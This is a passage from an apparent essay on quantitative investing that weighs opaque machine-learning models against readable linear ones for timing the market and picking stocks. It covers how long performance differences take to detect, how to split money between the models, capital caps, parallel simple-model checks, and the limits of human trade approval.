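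A true R² of 20% would be very surprising, because an investor who could use it would have an annual Sharpe ratio of perhaps 1.5, about three times the market's. The derivation assumes that the unpredictable part of returns has the same spread in every period, but real volatility varies a great deal. Even if the result is right, it is a poor reason to run any particular model, because it implies that existing models miss nearly all of the pattern.

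Other work suggests that complexity can help under the right conditions. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) shows mathematically that a random-feature model needs a minimum amount of shrinkage to beat a forecast of zero, and that a weaker signal requires more. If the signal weakens after training, the minimum rises, and the damage grows with the number of features. With enough shrinkage, Laguerre's portfolios beat a simple strategy that bets on reversals.

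On this evidence, a manager who only wants to time the market with a year of data gives up little or nothing by using the simple rule. The episode also supports part of Lueck's case. A manager who believed the model predicted recessions might have kept it for decades after 1975, expecting it to work in the next recession. Knowing that it followed momentum would have let the manager check whether momentum still worked. But the recession story was also a persuasive reason, so a firm that insists on reasons has to test them too.

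### What transparency costs when picking stocks

Models that choose among thousands of stocks have far more data than a model given 12 monthly returns, so complexity has a better chance of helping. Nagel thinks his criticism applies only partly to these stock-picking models. *Complexity in Factor Pricing Models*, by Didisheim, Ke and colleagues, again including Kelly and Malamud, reports that models with extremely large numbers of factors beat simpler ones on individual stocks "by a large margin". AQR said in November 2024 that complex models improved the performance of its stock-selection strategies by 50% to 100% compared with a simple linear approach.

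The study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu described earlier compares neural networks with a model that anyone can read, a linear regression on just three features (company size, price-to-book ratio and momentum). The regression had an R² of 0.16%, compared with 0.40% for the best neural network. The researchers also used each model's forecasts to buy the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and short the tenth with the lowest, weighting each stock by company size. Before trading costs, the yearly Sharpe ratio was 0.61 for the three-feature model and 1.35 for the best network. This is the same Kelly mentioned earlier, but many others have worked with the same public data.

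The gap may be smaller against a better linear model. In Barendse and Cheng's later estimates, a firm that picked the wrong network would have had a lower R² than with any of the linear methods. Trading costs also matter, because using a network often means more trading. Nobody seems to have run the best test of Rudin's argument, which would compare a neural network with a carefully built additive model on the same stocks, after costs, at a firm with no product to sell.

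These differences are large enough to worry about. In many uses of machine learning, it is easy to choose a readable model that is slightly less accurate, but in stock-picking an extra quarter of a percentage point of R² can double the Sharpe ratio.

A manager also can't expect to measure the cost of transparency from the firm's own results. Suppose a linear model has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and a network has one of 0.75. At 10% volatility, the network earns an extra 2.5% a year, or $12.5 million for a $500 million fund. If the two strategies' returns have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them also has a volatility of 10%. That difference would take (2 × 10 / 2.5)² = 64 years to reach two standard errors, or 16 years if the network doubled the linear model's Sharpe ratio instead.

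### Keep, limit, replace or retire

Since the firm won't know which model is better for decades, it has to decide based on how confident it is. The optimiser's formula can turn that confidence into an amount of money. Suppose the linear model has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and the network has 0.75 if it works and zero if it doesn't. Both have the same volatility, and their correlation is 0.5. The network's share of the money should then be:

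| Chance that the network works | Network's share |
|---|---|
| 33% | 0% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 75% | 59% |
| 100% | 80% |

Even a manager who is certain that the network works should leave a fifth of the money with the linear model, because the two don't always lose at the same time. A manager who thinks the network has a one-in-three chance of working should leave it out, because its expected return, though still positive, is too small to justify the added risk.

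The same table applies after a failure. If the manager started with a 75% chance that the network works, and it then lost 8% in a quarter, the method used earlier for a losing strategy lowers that chance to about 61% and the network's share to 43%. The loss is therefore a reason to limit the network but not to retire it. Retiring it would take evidence that is six times as likely if the network is broken as if it works. A bad quarter can't provide that evidence, but a replay that uncovers a fault in the training data could.

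Replacing the network is the better choice if a readable model does nearly as well in tests, because the firm can diagnose the next loss faster. It is a worse choice if the firm's only reason is to reassure clients. The linear model will have bad quarters too, and if it earns 2.5 percentage points a year less, clients will give up a lot of money in exchange for explanations of those quarters.

### Capital caps

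A cap limits the money that an opaque model controls. If a fund gives the model $100 million of its $500 million and the model loses 30%, the loss is 6% of the fund. The cap works equally well whether the cause is bad data, a changed market or something nobody has thought of, and the firm can apply it without understanding any of the model's forecasts.

The cap doesn't work as well if the network trades with borrowed money, because a fairly small fall in its shares can then wipe out the whole $100 million. The cap can also fail if the fund's other models hold the same stocks, so the firm should limit its total exposure to each stock and factor across all its models. AQR's "fifth of the signals" is not this kind of cap, because some signals can move much more money than others.

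Starting small and adding money slowly also tests how the model's trading affects prices, which simulations on past data leave out. According to *Algometrics* (2026), a complex model may trade more aggressively than a simple one, or act in step with models that other firms trained on similar data, and so change the prices it predicts. But $10 million of trades may not move prices, so a successful trial at that size doesn't show that the model can handle $500 million. Judging whether the model is any good also takes as many years with a small position as with a large one.

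### A simple model alongside

A firm can run a readable model every day alongside the opaque one, even if it never trades on the readable one. Comparing their returns can show, as Nagel's rule did, that a very expensive opaque model is doing something ordinary. If the readable model accounts for most of the opaque model's profits, the firm might as well use the readable one.

Comparing the two models' forecasts also helps engineers catch errors before orders go out. Suppose the forecasts for 3,000 stocks have a correlation of 0.8, and the firm measures both sets in standard deviations. The forecasts should then differ by more than two standard deviations for about five stocks a day. If they differ that much for 200 stocks one morning, someone has probably overwritten a parameter or loaded the wrong file, and the firm can stop trading. With a threshold of one standard deviation, the firm would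 get about 340 warnings on an ordinary day and soon learn to ignore them.

This check can't catch a mistake that both models share. The supplier's out-of-date accounts made the pump maker look too cheap, and a linear model using the same file would also have picked the stock. To catch that error, the simple model would need data from a different supplier. A firm that cancels every trade on which the models disagree gives up the trades where the network is supposed to earn its extra return.

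### Human approval

A person who approves trades can know things that the model's inputs leave out. If a company has agreed to sell itself for $40 a share in cash, its price will hardly move until the deal closes, and a forecast based on its past returns is meaningless. A portfolio manager who reads the news can reject a purchase based on that forecast in seconds. She can also stop a far too large order, though an automatic block does this more reliably.

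The reviewer is much less useful for judging ordinary forecasts. If the model is right about a stock's direction 52% of the time, most of its mistakes will look exactly like its successes, even if she reads the attributions. Reviewing 200 orders at five minutes each would also take almost 17 hours, so she will either approve most of them without thinking or look only at those that another check has flagged. In high-frequency trading, she can't approve individual orders, only new versions of the program.

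The firm can test whether her judgement helps by recording the returns of the stocks she rejects. If they return half a percentage point a month less than the ones she approves, with a monthly volatility of 8%, the firm needs about (2 × 8 / 0.5)² = 1,024 rejections to detect the difference. At two rejections a day, that takes roughly two years, or longer if she tends to reject similar stocks at the same time.
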